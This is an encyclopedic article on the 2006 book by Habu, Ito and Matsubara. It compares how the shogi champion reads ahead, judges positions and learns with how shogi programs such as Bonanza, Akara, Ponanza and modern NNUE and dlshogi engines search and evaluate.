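# 先を読む頭脳 (2006): Yoshiharu Habu's book with Takeshi Ito and Hitoshi Matsubara on how he thinks and how shogi programs search

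## The book, its authors and computer shogi in 2006

*先を読む頭脳* (*Saki o yomu zunō*, roughly "The Mind That Reads Ahead") is a Japanese book about how an expert thinks, published by Shinchosha in 2006. Its three authors are Yoshiharu Habu, a champion of shogi, or Japanese chess; Takeshi Ito, a cognitive scientist; and Hitoshi Matsubara, an artificial intelligence researcher who had written shogi programs since the 1970s. They examine how Habu works out what could follow from a position, judges which player is ahead, and learns, and they compare this with how shogi programs work. In 2006 those programs could beat most amateurs but had not yet beaten a professional.

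### The three authors

Habu, born in 1970, turned professional in December 1985, when he was fifteen. Professional shogi then had seven major titles, each contested yearly. He won his first in 1989 and held all seven at once from February to July 1996, the first player to do so. By the end of 2006 he had won more than sixty titles and held three of the seven, and the Japan Shogi Association, the professionals' own organisation, had named him player of the year fourteen times. He also plays Western chess and earned the international title of FIDE Master in 2004. When the book appeared, computers had mastered chess but not shogi.

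Ito studied shogi as a psychologist of thinking. KAKEN, Japan's public database of research grants, lists him at the University of Electro-Communications in Tokyo from 1995, with cognitive science and game informatics (the computer science of games) among his fields. In his shogi studies, he gave players of different strengths the same tasks. Ito and Matsubara (2003), in *将棋トッププロ棋士の認知過程の比較* ("Comparison between Cognitive Processes of Top-Class Shogi Players"), described two such tasks, remembering a position and choosing the next move, which they had given to players ranging from amateur beginners to four top professionals.

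Matsubara started on his first shogi program in 1977, when he first got his hands on a computer at university, as he recalls in a later history of the field. That history, by Matsubara, in *プロ棋士対コンピュータ将棋* ("Professional Players versus Computer Shogi"), is mostly about the campaign to beat professionals, in which he led the computer side. It ends on a different wish, though. Once a program had beaten a top professional, he hoped to go back to studying how a person's thinking about shogi changes with growing skill. He is a good player himself, an amateur fifth dan. (Dan are the grades of an accomplished player; amateurs work up to first dan through the lower kyu grades, and professionals have a separate and much stronger scale that starts at fourth dan.)

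### Shogi and its size

In shogi, two players use a board of nine by nine squares. Each starts with twenty pieces: a king, a rook, a bishop, two gold generals, two silver generals, two knights, two lances and nine pawns. They take turns moving, and as in chess, a player wins by trapping the enemy king so that it cannot escape capture. Most of the pieces are weaker than chess pieces and move only one square at a time, more easily forwards than back, but most can promote to a stronger form in the three rows farthest from their owner.

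Shogi pieces are flat wedges, all the same colour because captured pieces change sides. The direction a piece points shows whose it is. A player keeps captured pieces in hand and, on any later turn, may place one on an empty square as their own instead of moving a piece on the board. This is called a drop, and it accounts for most of the difficulty of shogi for a computer.

In chess, captured pieces leave the game for good, so the choices dwindle as the board empties. In shogi all forty pieces stay in play, because players can return the pieces they capture to the board as their own. A player who has one gold general in hand and is not in check can drop it on at least forty-two squares, since the other thirty-nine pieces fill at most thirty-nine of the eighty-one. With a silver general in hand as well, there are at least forty-three empty squares and eighty-six possible drops. Pawns, lances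 and knights have some restrictions. Players collect pieces as the fighting goes on, so the choices tend to increase towards the end of the game, when a single mistake can lose it.

Kunihito Hoki, then a chemist at Tohoku University, had written the shogi program Bonanza. His slides from about 2007, *ゲーム木探索の最適制御* ("Optimal Control of Game-Tree Search"), use eighty as the number of moves available in a shogi position. They also list the usual estimates of how many ways each game can run from the first move to the last, along with how well computers played it.

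| Game | Possible games, roughly | Standing of programs, about 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Checkers | 10^30 | ahead of people |
| Othello | 10^60 | ahead of people |
| Chess | 10^120 | ahead of people |
| Shogi | 10^220 | a little above amateur fifth dan |
| Go | 10^360 | amateur first kyu, just short of first dan |

These figures are rough estimates, made by multiplying together the number of choices at each stage of a game. The chess figure comes from the mathematician Claude Shannon, who in 1950 assumed about a thousand possibilities for each pair of moves, one by White and one by Black, and forty such pairs in a game, which gives 1,000^40, or 10^120. For shogi, eighty choices at each turn give 10^220 after about 116 turns, an ordinary length for a professional game.

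Matsubara attributes the difference between chess's 10^120 possible games and shogi's 10^220 to the reuse of captured pieces, and concludes that shogi is far harder for a computer. That was true at the time, but more because of the computation needed to look one move further than because of the totals, since no machine comes near playing out even 10^120 games. Three plies (a ply is one move by one side) make 27,000 sequences if there are thirty choices each time, and 512,000 if there are eighty. A shogi program therefore has to stop sooner than a chess program on the same hardware, or find more lines that it can safely skip.

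### How strong the programs were

Chess had been a test problem for artificial intelligence almost since the field began around 1950. According to Matsubara, early chess programs imitated strong human players, who consider only a few promising moves. Programmers tried to give the machine enough chess knowledge to do the same, but they couldn't supply enough, and the programs often discarded the right move without examining it. In the 1970s, with faster computers, programmers had their programs examine every legal move instead. Chess programs improved steadily from then on and reached professional level in the 1980s.

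In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, a supercomputer with more than 500 special chess processors, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, while examining some 200 million moves a second. The two had one win each and three draws when Kasparov blundered early in the sixth and last game, and Matsubara thinks Kasparov was probably still the better player. Even so, a machine had reached the top level of chess by a method that no human player uses. Matsubara draws a comparison common in his field with aeroplanes, which fly on a different principle from birds.

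The comparison is awkward for anyone who took up computer chess to understand thinking. If a program can play like a champion without thinking like one, researchers can't learn much from its success about how the champion thinks, and have to study the champion instead.

Shogi programming began in 1975, a quarter of a century after chess programming. The late start was mainly due to the game's difficulty, but Matsubara also blames Japanese academia, which did not accept games as a respectable research topic until the late 1990s. Programs for home computers went on sale in the 1980s but were very weak. They reached amateur first dan in the mid-1990s and then gained about one dan every two years.

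By about 2005 Matsubara had mostly stopped winning against shogi programs. He thinks he was much harder for a program to beat than other fifth-dan amateurs because he knew how programs worked, so his losses are fair evidence of how strong the programs had become. Around the same time, the Japan Shogi Association barred its professionals from playing computers without permission. Matsubara takes this as a sign that the professionals, too, expected an even contest with computers.

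In May 2006 Bonanza won the world computer shogi championship. Hoki had settled on its design in 2004 after coming across the literature on computer chess, and the program considered every legal move. Its win weakens but does not refute Matsubara's later remark that chess methods, applied unchanged, would not beat the shogi champion, since beating other programs was still a long way from beating the champion, and Hoki had changed more than the search. The win does show that the book appeared just as programs were starting to choose moves in a less human way.

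How long professionals would stay ahead was an open question. Kotani (2007) asked when programs would catch up in the subtitle of *コンピュータ将棋の頭脳* ("The Brain of Computer Shogi"), a textbook for advanced students. In March 2007 Bonanza played well but lost a public game to Akira Watanabe, holder of the Ryūō title. Programs first beat a professional in October 2010, when Matsubara and colleagues linked four of them to choose each move by weighted vote and defeated Ichiyo Shimizu, the leading woman professional. The match was meant to lead to a game against a top professional, and they had hoped to play Habu.

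All this came after the book. In 2006 Habu was much stronger than the programs, and a difference between how he and a program chose moves could still look like something the program lacked. That interpretation is harder to sustain now that programs have overtaken the champions. A profile of Ito's laboratory, the University of Electro-Communications' *人間の知を拡張するゲームＡＩの可能性を追究* ("Exploring the Potential of Game AI to Extend Human Knowledge"), dates the end of the contest to 2017, when Go followed shogi. Ito's research reversed direction accordingly, and from 2018 to 2023 he led a project on what people can learn from programs stronger than themselves. KAKEN lists Matsubara and Hoki among the co-investigators.

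### The interview with Habu

Two years before the book, Ito and Matsubara published an analysis of an interview with Habu. *将棋熟達者の発話にみる思考と認知* ("Thought and Cognition in the Speech of Shogi Experts") is a seven-page technical report that the Information Processing Society of Japan issued in June 2004, in a series it does not peer-review.

The two researchers said they interviewed Habu because their experiments had left it largely unclear how an expert manages to perform so well. The experiments had shown that players of different strength differ in how they take in and think about shogi. A memory test can establish that a professional rebuilds a position better than a beginner does, and a next-move problem can establish that the professional picks a better move. But the experimenter can't learn from either result what the professional was looking for, or which years of practice taught them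 to look for it. From Habu's answers, the researchers drew what they called new findings on how an expert thinks, perceives the game and learns.

Interviews are easily confused with verbal protocols, another kind of evidence that psychologists of problem-solving often use. For a verbal protocol, the researcher gives the player a position and asks them to say aloud whatever passes through their mind while they look for a move. From the recording, the researcher can count the moves the player mentioned, note their order, and measure how far ahead the player followed each line before dropping it. In an interview, the player answers questions about how they think in general, away from any particular decision. If an interviewer asks Habu how many moves he considers, he has to summarize thousands of positions from memory, and his answer is also shaped by whatever theory of his own play he has formed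 over the years.

The abstract of the 2004 report shows that its "speech data" came from an interview, though the term could also describe verbal protocols. Ito (2013), in *コンピュータ囲碁を用いて９路盤囲碁の研究をするプロ棋士の思考過程* ("How a Professional Thinks When Studying Nine-by-Nine Go with a Program"), named the two methods separately and used both to follow a professional whose opinion of a Go program changed with use. The player first probed the program's habits, then found it surprisingly weak in the endgame, and eventually began to build on unexpected good moves that it found earlier in the game.

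Interviews and experiments each reveal things that the other misses. Learning shogi takes far longer than a half-hour experiment, so an account of how Habu learned has to come from him or from people who watched him. The same goes for his reasons for preferring one style of play to another. An interview is much weaker evidence of how he chooses a move. Skilled people do a great deal quickly and without noticing, and when asked to explain it they may give a sensible account of what a player ought to do. Habu could be sincere and still be wrong about how many moves he looks at, so a claim of that sort needs to be checked with a protocol or an experiment. By 2006 Habu was also a co-author, so he could choose and revise his words in a way that the subject of a recording does not.

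Judging by the 2003 comparison of four top professionals, what Habu says about seeing a position probably holds for other players of his class, but what he says about calculating from it may hold mainly for him. The four players' eye movements and ways of rebuilding a position from memory had much in common, which suggested that they took in and understood the board in similar ways. They differed considerably in how they read ahead, both in what they gave weight to and in how they reached a decision.

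## How Habu and a program read ahead

Interviewers often ask Habu how many moves he reads ahead, and he finds the question hard to answer honestly. He explained why in *決断力を磨く* ("Honing the Power of Decision"), a 2007 lecture at a Doshisha University symposium. Reading ahead, or *yomi*, means mentally working out the moves and replies that could follow from a position. It is only part of how he chooses a move, and he doubts that being able to read a hundred thousand moves would be enough to make a player strong.

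### From eighty moves to one

Habu starts with intuition. A position offers about eighty possible moves, and thinking about them all would take more than a day. He therefore picks out two or three candidate moves worth reading and drops the rest at first sight. He compares this to focusing a camera by guessing roughly where the centre of the picture is and closing in on it. Experience helps him mostly by letting him recognise many bad moves at once, even when he can't see which move is best.

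Next, Habu imagines that he has played one of the candidates and asks what he would do in the opponent's place. The opponent also has two or three sensible answers, and each answer allows two or three more. Habu puts the total for ten moves ahead at 3^10, or 59,049 lines. He also estimates that a person can consider about one move a second at best. At that speed, 59,049 moves would take more than sixteen hours, longer than a professional gets for a whole game. He must therefore often find only one move worth following, or abandon most lines early.

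Habu explains that reading gives him a few main lines, and that he then considers the position as a whole, asking whether this is a moment to attack, defend or wait. Shogi players call this sense of the whole position *taikyokukan*. Once he has a direction, he has far fewer moves to choose from.

Even then he often has no clear answer. He describes something closer to groping in the dark than to what he says people imagine, a professional who sees hundreds or thousands of moves ahead and plays each move with confidence. He decides without being sure who stands better, the opponent replies, and he has to decide again. He may spend an hour or two on a single move, but after thirty minutes to an hour he has usually run out of new things to read. By that point he knows roughly what the board will look like ten moves down each line, and much of the remaining time is hesitation because he can't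 choose between them. When he is playing well, he stops thinking sooner and reads no more moves than usual.

How much a player has to read ahead depends on the stage of the game. For the opening, players memorise *jōseki*, established sequences of good moves. Habu regards knowing these as a prerequisite, and the part he cares about begins where the known moves end. In the endgame, the player often has to work out whether one side can force checkmate. This requires reading out the moves, because a feeling for the general direction of play can't settle it. Habu finds programs most useful here. After a game he gives them such positions, and they usually find an answer in five or ten minutes.

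### What changes with skill

This is a player's theory of his own thinking, but an earlier experiment is relevant to part of it. Ito (1999), in *将棋における人間の認知過程* ("Human Cognitive Process on Shogi"), examined how players of different strengths chose a move. Players of about amateur fifth kyu, five grades below first dan, went through the same sequence of thinking as top amateurs. Ito calls this sequence a "shogi player script", borrowing psychology's term for a learned routine for a familiar situation, such as ordering a meal in a restaurant. The players differed in what they noticed. Stronger players took a wider view of the board, talked more about the places that mattered, and sensed which move was promising before they had read far ahead.

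This matches what Habu says about the first step. If a modest club player already goes through the same routine as experts, the routine can't be what makes Habu a champion. His skill may lie instead in the two or three moves that come to mind at the start, and Ito's result suggests that these get better as players get stronger.

Applying the comparison to Habu is an extrapolation, because the strongest players in it were amateurs. Also, a player who senses a move before reading deeply may still have read a little. A strong player might check a line three moves long so quickly that it feels like seeing the answer. If Habu does this, some of what he calls intuition is reading that he no longer notices.

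### How a program searches

A program represents the possible futures as a game tree. The current position is the root, each legal move is a branch leading to a new position, and each new position has branches of its own. The whole tree is far too big to search, so the program stops after a certain number of plies and scores the positions it has reached with an evaluation function, a formula that gives higher numbers to positions that are better for the program.

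It then works backwards from these scores by a rule called minimax. Wherever the opponent is to move, the program assumes that the opponent will choose the lowest score, and wherever it is to move itself, it takes the highest. Suppose that the program has three moves, the opponent has three replies to each, and the search stops there, after two plies:

| Program's move | First reply | Second reply | Third reply | Value of the move |
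|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 30 | 60 | 30 |
| B | 20 | 70 | 50 | 20 |
| C | 90 | 10 | 80 | 10 |

Move C could lead to 90, the best score in the table, but only if the opponent blunders. A sensible opponent would answer with the second reply and hold the program to 10. Move A guarantees 30 whatever the opponent does, so the program plays A.

The program can reach the same conclusion with less work by using alpha-beta pruning. It first scores all three replies to A and finds that A guarantees 30. It then turns to B, where the first reply brings the score down to 20. The other two replies can't raise B's score, because the opponent is free to choose the first, so the program skips them. For C, it scores two replies before finding the 10, then skips the third. It has scored six positions instead of nine. Alpha is the score already guaranteed to the program, and beta is the corresponding limit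 that the opponent can impose. The program uses these values to abandon a branch once that branch can't affect the result.

How many positions the program can skip depends on the order in which it examines them. If it had scored the 10 first under C, it would have needed to score only five positions. If it had taken the moves in the order C, B, A and looked at the opponent's best reply to each one last, it would have had to score all nine.

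For larger trees with b moves at each step and a depth of d plies, *将棋の棋譜の指し手から意図を読み取る* ("Reading Intentions from the Moves of Shogi Game Records"), an article in a University of Tokyo journal, gives about b^d positions to search with plain minimax and about b^(d/2) with alpha-beta. A program that orders its moves well can therefore look about twice as far ahead for the same work.

As an illustration, take a shogi position with eighty legal moves at every step and look five plies ahead:

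| Method | Final positions |
|---|---|
| Every move, no pruning | 80^5 = 3,276,800,000 |
| Every move, alpha-beta with perfect ordering | 80^3 + 80^2 − 1 = 518,399 |
| Three candidates at each step | 3^5 = 243 |

The middle figure counts the positions the program must examine to prove two things. To prove that its chosen move is as good as its score, it needs to consider only one move of its own at each turn, but all eighty replies at each of the opponent's two turns, which makes 80^2 positions. To prove that no other move is better, it must consider all eighty of its own moves at each of its three turns, but only one good reply to each, which makes 80^3. Both counts include the position at the end of the best line, so the total is 80^3 + 80^2 − 1.

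According to Habu's lecture, a program searches about four million positions a second. At that speed, the unpruned search takes about fourteen minutes and the perfectly pruned one about an eighth of a second. The player with three candidates has 363 moves to consider, including intermediate moves, which takes about six minutes at one move a second. A person can also prune. Anyone who sees that a move loses a rook for nothing will drop it without working through the opponent's other replies. With perfect ordering, pruning reduces the 243 final positions to 35.

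No program orders its moves perfectly, but programs can save work in other ways, such as null-move pruning, which Hoki used in Bonanza. The program lets one side skip a turn. If that side still does so well that the opponent would have avoided the position, the program drops the position without a full search. Unlike alpha-beta, this can give the wrong result, because in some positions a player would be better off skipping a turn. With all its shortcuts, Bonanza took roughly three times as long for each extra ply in the opening and five times as long in the endgame.

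Because Habu keeps three candidate moves, the number of positions he considers also triples with each move he reads ahead. The program reaches the same rate of growth by starting from practically every legal move and quickly finding reasons to stop examining most of them.

A program also needs a rule for when to stop searching. According to Matsubara, each of the four programs in Akara 2010, the system that beat Shimizu, proposed a move after about two minutes. If all four agreed, Akara played the move at once. If they didn't, they searched for another two minutes and voted again, up to about eight minutes in all. The extra time was useful because a program that reads deeper sometimes changes its choice, whereas Habu seldom gains as much from a second hour on a move.

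### Why imitating people failed

The early chess programs that imitated people used selective search, following only the few moves that their programmers' rules marked as promising. The risk of dropping a right move accumulates with each ply. If the rules keep the right move nine times out of ten, for example, the chance that they keep every right move in a line of five plies is 0.9^5, or 59 per cent, and for ten plies it is 35 per cent. If they keep it ninety-nine times in a hundred, the chance over ten plies is 90 per cent. Selective search can therefore work very well for someone with Habu's judgement but badly for a program with a beginner's judgement.

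A faster computer would help little if the program's rules had discarded a good move. It could search the remaining moves more deeply, but it would still never examine the discarded one. Full-width search, which examines every legal move, improved as computers got faster because it could use the extra speed to search deeper. Its mistakes come from stopping too soon or scoring the final positions badly, and each new generation of hardware reduces the first kind.

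A full-width program still searches faster when it guesses well which move to try first, as the order of A, B and C showed. A wrong guess only slows it down, but it can make a selective program discard a good move without searching it.

People also miss good moves this way. Habu says that human thinking has blind spots because players find some moves almost physically repellent, or don't want to play them because they would leave the pieces in an ugly shape. He says a program will sometimes show that one of these moves was good.

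Shogi offers many more choices at each turn than chess, so its programmers had more reason to keep discarding moves. Even so, Takizawa reports in *Computer Shogi 2000 through 2004* that the strong shogi programs of those years had the same basic structure as chess programs, with some methods added to handle the differences between the games. Bonanza's championship in 2006 then showed that full-width search could win in shogi as well.

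In 2010, people rather than the programs chose Akara's opening strategy. They picked one that tends to lead to sharp fighting, because programs were relatively poor at slow manoeuvring. This weakness is roughly what one would expect of a machine that relies on search depth. A search can find the consequences of a move in a sharp fight because they appear within a few plies, whereas a slightly misplaced general may not matter for thirty.

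### Birds and aeroplanes

Matsubara compares computers with aeroplanes, which fly without copying birds. The comparison is good advice for engineers, and the history of computer chess supports it. On whether a program explains human thought, though, it shows only that the program's method may differ from the human's. Finding out whether and where they differ requires studying both. Even birds and aeroplanes have a good deal in common. Both stay up by pushing air downwards with their wings, and the same physics explains why both need wings of a certain size.

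Habu and a program both have to consider the opponent's best reply, and both have to stop reading ahead long before the end of the game and judge the position they have reached. Shogi requires this of any player, so a program can show why nobody can manage by reading ahead alone. It can't show how Habu narrows eighty possible moves to three, which is what a psychologist most wants to know.

One position allows a direct comparison between professionals and Bonanza. Ito, Matsubara and the computer scientist Reijer Grimbergen had used it in research published in 2005, in which the professionals concentrated on three pawn moves. Hoki had Bonanza search the position to a basic depth of twelve plies, about a hundred million positions. Bonanza chose one of the professionals' three moves, but only 18 per cent of its search went to that move. Another 43 per cent went to a rook move that was not among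 the three, and less than 4 per cent went to another of the professionals' candidates.

Alpha-beta spends most of its effort on moves that it can't quickly refute, so a large share of the search doesn't mean that the program rated the rook move highly. This is also only one position, but it still shows that a program and a professional can choose the same move after considering very different things. Anyone who wants to use a program as a model of a player has to compare what each considers and overlooks, as well as what they finally play.

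Habu thinks of getting stronger at shogi as subtraction, cutting away more and more, while computers improve by adding processing power, so the two seem to him to be moving in opposite directions. Ito's experiment supports his view of human improvement, since the stronger players sensed the promising move earlier. A full-width program gets stronger on a faster machine even if its first guess doesn't improve.

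In 2007 Habu suspected that the ways he and programs read ahead would not stay completely different, and in one respect he was right. Ten years later, DeepMind's AlphaZero beat a champion shogi program while examining roughly a thousandth as many positions a second. Selective search had worked after all, because AlphaZero had learned from games against itself which moves to try first. But it still examined tens of thousands of positions a second, while Habu examined one.

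## How Habu and a program judge positions and learn

After reading ahead, Habu or a program must judge which player stands better. Shogi teaching books usually tell players to consider material (who has won the more valuable pieces), how active the pieces are, how safe each king is, and whose turn it is. The list is easy to learn, but its items often conflict, as when one player is a silver general down but has every other piece pointing at the opponent's exposed king.

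Even the second item takes some judgement. A book on professionals' intuition, quoted in the blog *PDCA Diary*, compares idle pieces to idle staff. Idle pieces are a burden because the player has to make moves to protect them, or the opponent will capture and use them. A player with active pieces can therefore be ahead even after losing material.

### Habu's sense of the whole position

As Habu described it in 2007, his *taikyokukan* helps him choose a direction of play more than it helps him evaluate the position. For example, he can decide it is time to defend without being sure who stands better.

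Professionals don't all seem to judge positions in the same way. The four whom Ito and Matsubara compared in 2003 gave weight to different things, so Habu's sense of the whole position may not be typical of professionals.

It also has to be sensitive to small details. In a 2012 magazine column, *情報化の時代に* ("In the Information Age"), Habu writes that shogi has many positions that look alike but are completely different because one pawn is a square away. He often mixes them up in his memory, which is one reason he values an accurate database.

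### How Habu learns

Habu started playing at six and won the national primary-school championship in sixth grade. In 1982 he became a pupil of the professional Tatsuya Futakami, and three years later he became the third player to turn professional while still at middle school. Getting there took him nine years, which is close to the usual time. Kazuki Kimura, another professional, said in a 2018 lecture, *人工知能について思うこと* ("Thoughts on Artificial Intelligence"), that becoming a professional takes about ten years and had taken him twelve.

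Much of a player's learning happens in *kansōsen*, the review just after a game in which the two opponents go over it together and try moves that neither of them played. The loser knows from the result only that something went wrong, but in the review the opponent may reveal that they had felt comfortable since a quiet move twenty turns before the losing blunder. Ito's 2001–2002 research project on expert learning centered on this review, and KAKEN lists self-explanation, in which learners explain their reasoning to themselves, among the project's keywords.

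Habu also studies other people's games. By 2012 he was using a database of about 80,000, which he could search by player, strategy or date. He mostly looked at recent games, but he also went through many by Kōzō Masuda, a champion famous for inventing new moves. He was greatly shocked that Masuda had played with a modern sense of speed in the 1940s and 1950s. Habu thinks Masuda was thirty or forty years ahead, and that nobody at the time could understand what he was doing.

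A large collection helps Habu see the overall picture, and sorting what he needs from what he doesn't helps him organise his thoughts. For him, what matters is whether a player can select from all this information in their own way and absorb the essentials. New ideas used to appear in official games, and other players answered them in later ones. Habu had noticed that by 2012 players were sometimes settling a line in private before anyone had played it officially, so nobody could later trace how they had reached the conclusion.

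In *対局というコミュニケーション* ("The Game as Communication"), a January 2022 conversation with Sota Fujii, then nineteen and the holder of four titles, Habu said that experience had made him stronger in some ways and weaker in others. A player who remembers many old games also remembers old judgments about them, some of which later players have overturned. Learning at this level includes noticing which of those judgments no longer hold.

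### Turning a position into a number

A program's evaluation function has to reduce all the items on a player's list to one number. The simplest way is a weighted sum:

V = w1 f1 + w2 f2 + w3 f3 + ...

Each f is a feature, something the program can count in the position, and each w is a weight, the number of points one unit of that feature is worth. Suppose a program uses three features to compare two moves. One wins a pawn, and the other brings a general back to protect the king.

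| Feature | Weight | After taking the pawn | After protecting the king |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pawns won, minus pawns lost | 100 | 1 | 0 |
| Squares the rook can reach, minus the opponent's | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Defended squares beside the king, minus the opponent's | 20 | 0 | 3 |
| **V** | | **120** | **80** |

With these weights the program takes the pawn. If a defended square were worth 40 points instead of 20, the move that protects the king would score 140 and the program would choose it.

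Before Bonanza, shogi programmers mostly chose such weights themselves, then corrected them after watching the program play. This is manageable for three weights but not for thousands. Asking an expert doesn't solve the problem, because a professional who feels that a king's defence is a little thin can't say whether that is worth 20 points or 40. Youhei Takizawa and Ito (2007) point out in *5×5 Shogi System which can Describe Knowledge Intuitively* that experts' knowledge is hard to get out of them and then has to be programmed.

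### How Bonanza got its weights

Hoki found a way to set the weights without asking anyone. As a chemist, he studied how to control chemical reactions, and in 2005 he applied the mathematics he used for this, optimal control theory, to shogi. In chemistry he looked for the controls that would steer a reaction along a desired path. For shogi he treated the moves strong players had made as the desired path and the weights as the controls. Other game programs had already learned their weights. Hoki's slides list earlier work on backgammon and Othello, as well as a shogi program, GPS Shogi, that learned from game records how to arrange its pieces in the opening.

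For each position in the records, Bonanza scores every legal move after a very short search and compares the player's move with the others. Ideally, no other move scores higher. Suppose that in the example above, a professional protected the king. The program gives that move 80 and the pawn capture 120, so it scores the capture 40 points above the professional's choice.

The features show which weights to change. Taking the pawn is better by one pawn, protecting the king is better by three defended squares, and the rook is equally free after both. The program should therefore lower the pawn weight, raise the king weight and leave the rook weight alone. In steps of five points, this gives:

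| Steps taken | Pawn weight | King weight | Taking the pawn | Protecting the king | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 20 | 120 | 80 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 95 | 25 | 115 | 95 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 90 | 30 | 110 | 110 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 85 | 35 | 105 | 125 | 0.27 |

After the third step, the program scores the professional's move higher than the alternative. The last column shows the penalty for disagreeing with the professional, calculated with a formula from *Reading Intentions from the Moves of Shogi Game Records*, T(x) = 1/(1 + e^(ax)). x is the score of the professional's move minus that of the alternative, and a, which sets how sharply the penalty changes, is 0.05 in this example. The penalty is close to 1 when the alternative scores much higher and close to 0 when the professional's move does. Added up over all the alternatives, it roughly counts how many the program wrongly rates above the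 professional's move.

The curve is deliberately nearly flat at both ends, so that large disagreements have little effect on the weights. A professional may give up a rook because it leads to checkmate nine plies later, which is too far ahead for Bonanza's very short search to find. If the program changed its weights until it rated giving up a rook as good in itself, it would play worse everywhere else.

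Hoki's method adds up the penalties from all the positions before it changes any weight, so a single game rarely determines how a weight changes. It then moves each weight by a fixed step in the direction that reduces the total, and repeats this with smaller steps. Hoki also had to hold the combined value of the pieces constant, because otherwise the program could avoid disagreement by setting every weight to zero and scoring all moves the same. He added a penalty for large weights to discourage the program from fitting chance patterns in the data.

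Bonanza adjusted about 10,000 weights in this way, using 60,000 games. Half were professional games, and the rest came from the online club Shogi Club 24 and were mostly games in which a king had escaped into the enemy camp.

Some of the results resemble what a shogi teacher would say. Bonanza valued a gold general at 527 points, a pawn at 106 and a promoted pawn at only 272, although a promoted pawn moves exactly like a gold. These are exchange values, which combine one side's loss with the other side's gain, and a promoted pawn turns back into an ordinary pawn when captured. Bonanza also deducted up to 61 points from a rook that could hardly move forwards or backwards and up to 72 from one that could hardly move sideways. A completely hemmed-in rook therefore lost more than the value of a pawn, which fits the comparison with idle staff.

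Other results were nonsense. Hoki gives an example in which the king is on an unusual square at the far edge of the board, and an enemy rook is worth +344 on one square and −382 on the square next to it. No shogi principle explains this difference, which probably arose because too few games contained such positions. A person who had never seen a king there would still assume that neighbouring squares were similar.

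### Human judgement inside a program

Bonanza, which won the 2006 championship, does not easily fit a simple contrast between a human who judges and a machine that calculates. The program relied on full-width search and used no shogi knowledge to choose a strategy, but its evaluation of the positions at the end of each line came from strong players' games. Hoki's method captured some of those players' judgement without anyone having to put it into words.

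He extracted only their choices, though, not their reasons. The method uses the fact that a professional protected the king, but not whether the professional feared an attack or was just waiting. It also blends thousands of players' games into one set of weights. If top professionals weigh things differently, as the 2003 comparison suggests, Bonanza's weights may not match those of any one player. A game in which Masuda was thirty years ahead of everyone else counts as one game among 60,000. Habu, with a database of similar size, could pick it out and learn more from it than from a hundred ordinary ones.

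A weighted sum also captures Habu's point about pawns poorly. Moving a pawn one square changes only the terms that involve that pawn, so the total usually changes little, even if the position is now lost. The program then has to find the difference by searching. Bonanza reduced this problem by using some features that combined the king with two other pieces, but it still added up the contributions of all its features.

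A score also doesn't provide a plan. In a February 2007 doctoral thesis, *名人を目指すコンピュータ将棋* ("Towards Master-Level Play of Shogi"), Jun Nagashima called the opening one of computer shogi's weak points, because it demands a long-term view that is difficult to give a program. This gap between Habu and the programs was real when the book appeared, but it was much less clear that it would last.

### From Akara to the Meijin

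In Akara's game against Shimizu in October 2010, the program's scores differed greatly from professionals' judgments of who was ahead. According to Matsubara, professionals thought the game was even, or that Shimizu was ahead, until Akara pulled away near the end. Akara's scores had it ahead from the opening onwards. In the middle of the game, it played a move that looked like a mistake but was hard to answer. Shimizu used up her time on it and then erred when she had only a minute for each move. The result doesn't prove that Akara's scores were right, since a player can lose a good position when short of time.

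In 2013 programs won three games against male professionals, lost one and drew one, according to Ito and Kyohei Kawaguchi's *アドバンスド将棋におけるコンピュータと人間の協調問題解決* ("Cooperative Problem Solving with Computer in Playing Advanced Shogi", 2014). Ito and Kawaguchi still considered the programs' strength uneven, because programs were far more accurate than people at the very end of a game but in many ways fell short of human feeling in the opening and middle game.

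Ito and Kawaguchi asked whether people could make use of this. They had two of Japan's top amateurs, Noboru Kosaku and Masato Shinoda, think aloud while playing against a program with the help of the same program. Both treated differences of up to about 100 points as noise, and within that margin they chose positions where their own experience would help. Kosaku mainly used the program to check his own ideas. He once dropped a bishop, a move the program had not suggested, because he was convinced it was right. Shinoda gave the program's judgment as much weight as his own. In one late position he first favored a different silver move from Bonanza's, but after checking the lines he trusted Bonanza's. Both relied on the program more as the game neared its end.

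Ito and Kawaguchi saw that if programs became stronger than people in every part of the game, there might no longer be a reason for a human to choose among their moves.

Matsubara had predicted that programs would reach the level of the top professionals by 2015. In April and May 2017 the program Ponanza beat Amahiko Sato, who held the Meijin title, one of the most prestigious in shogi. Each side had five hours per game. Kimura explains that the organisers considered three hours rather short and thought six would tire the human player. He thinks the conditions were good enough for Sato to show his full strength. Programs could have overtaken people before this match.

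A review in *Bulletin JASA* (2017) of a book by Ponanza's developer reports that the program improved so fast once it used machine learning that even its developer found it unsettling. The developer compares AI to black magic and thinks researchers have to accept that they won't fully understand it. Nobody can explain every score from a program with a vast number of learned weights, as someone could with three weights set by hand.

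Later in 2017, AlphaZero removed the human examples as well. Sasaki and Seki (2024) note in *将棋解説文の構成要素を考慮した解説文生成手法の検討* ("A Method for Generating Shogi Commentary from Its Components") that it learned from the rules alone. Unlike Bonanza's judgement, AlphaZero's could not be seen as borrowed from people.

### How current engines judge and choose

Two kinds of shogi engine now lead the field, and the engine developers Shiba and Noda describe how each works in *将棋AIの進化と最前線* ("The Evolution and Frontier of Shogi AI"). The first kind runs on ordinary processors and still uses alpha-beta search. Its evaluation function, NNUE, which Yu Nasu introduced in 2018, is a small neural network. Each possible input pairs a king's square with the type and place of one other piece, for a total of 81 × 1,548 = 125,388. Because the network has several layers, the value of one pairing can depend on the others,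 which a plain weighted sum doesn't allow. A move changes only a few inputs, so the engine stays fast by updating its previous calculation instead of starting again.

The second kind, which includes the engine dlshogi, runs on graphics processors and uses a much larger network. The position goes in as 104 simple images, such as one that marks the squares with the first player's pawns. Two results come out, an estimate of the chance of winning and a probability for each move. The engine then repeatedly explores the move with the highest value of

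Q + c × P × √(total visits) / (1 + visits to this move)

where Q is the estimated chance of winning after the move, P is the probability the network gave it, and c is a constant. Suppose that c is 1 and the engine has made 100 visits. Move A has Q = 0.55, P = 0.7 and 84 visits, which gives 0.63. Move B has Q = 0.50, P = 0.3 and 16 visits, which gives 0.68. The engine looks at B next, although A seems better so far, because it has spent relatively little time on B.

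Shiba and Noda compare search to a person's reading ahead, and evaluation to a person's sense of the whole position. The comparison fits an alpha-beta engine fairly well, but Habu also uses his sense of the whole position to decide which moves to consider. The larger networks come closer to this because their move probabilities guide the search from the start, though they still don't output reasons such as "it is time to defend".

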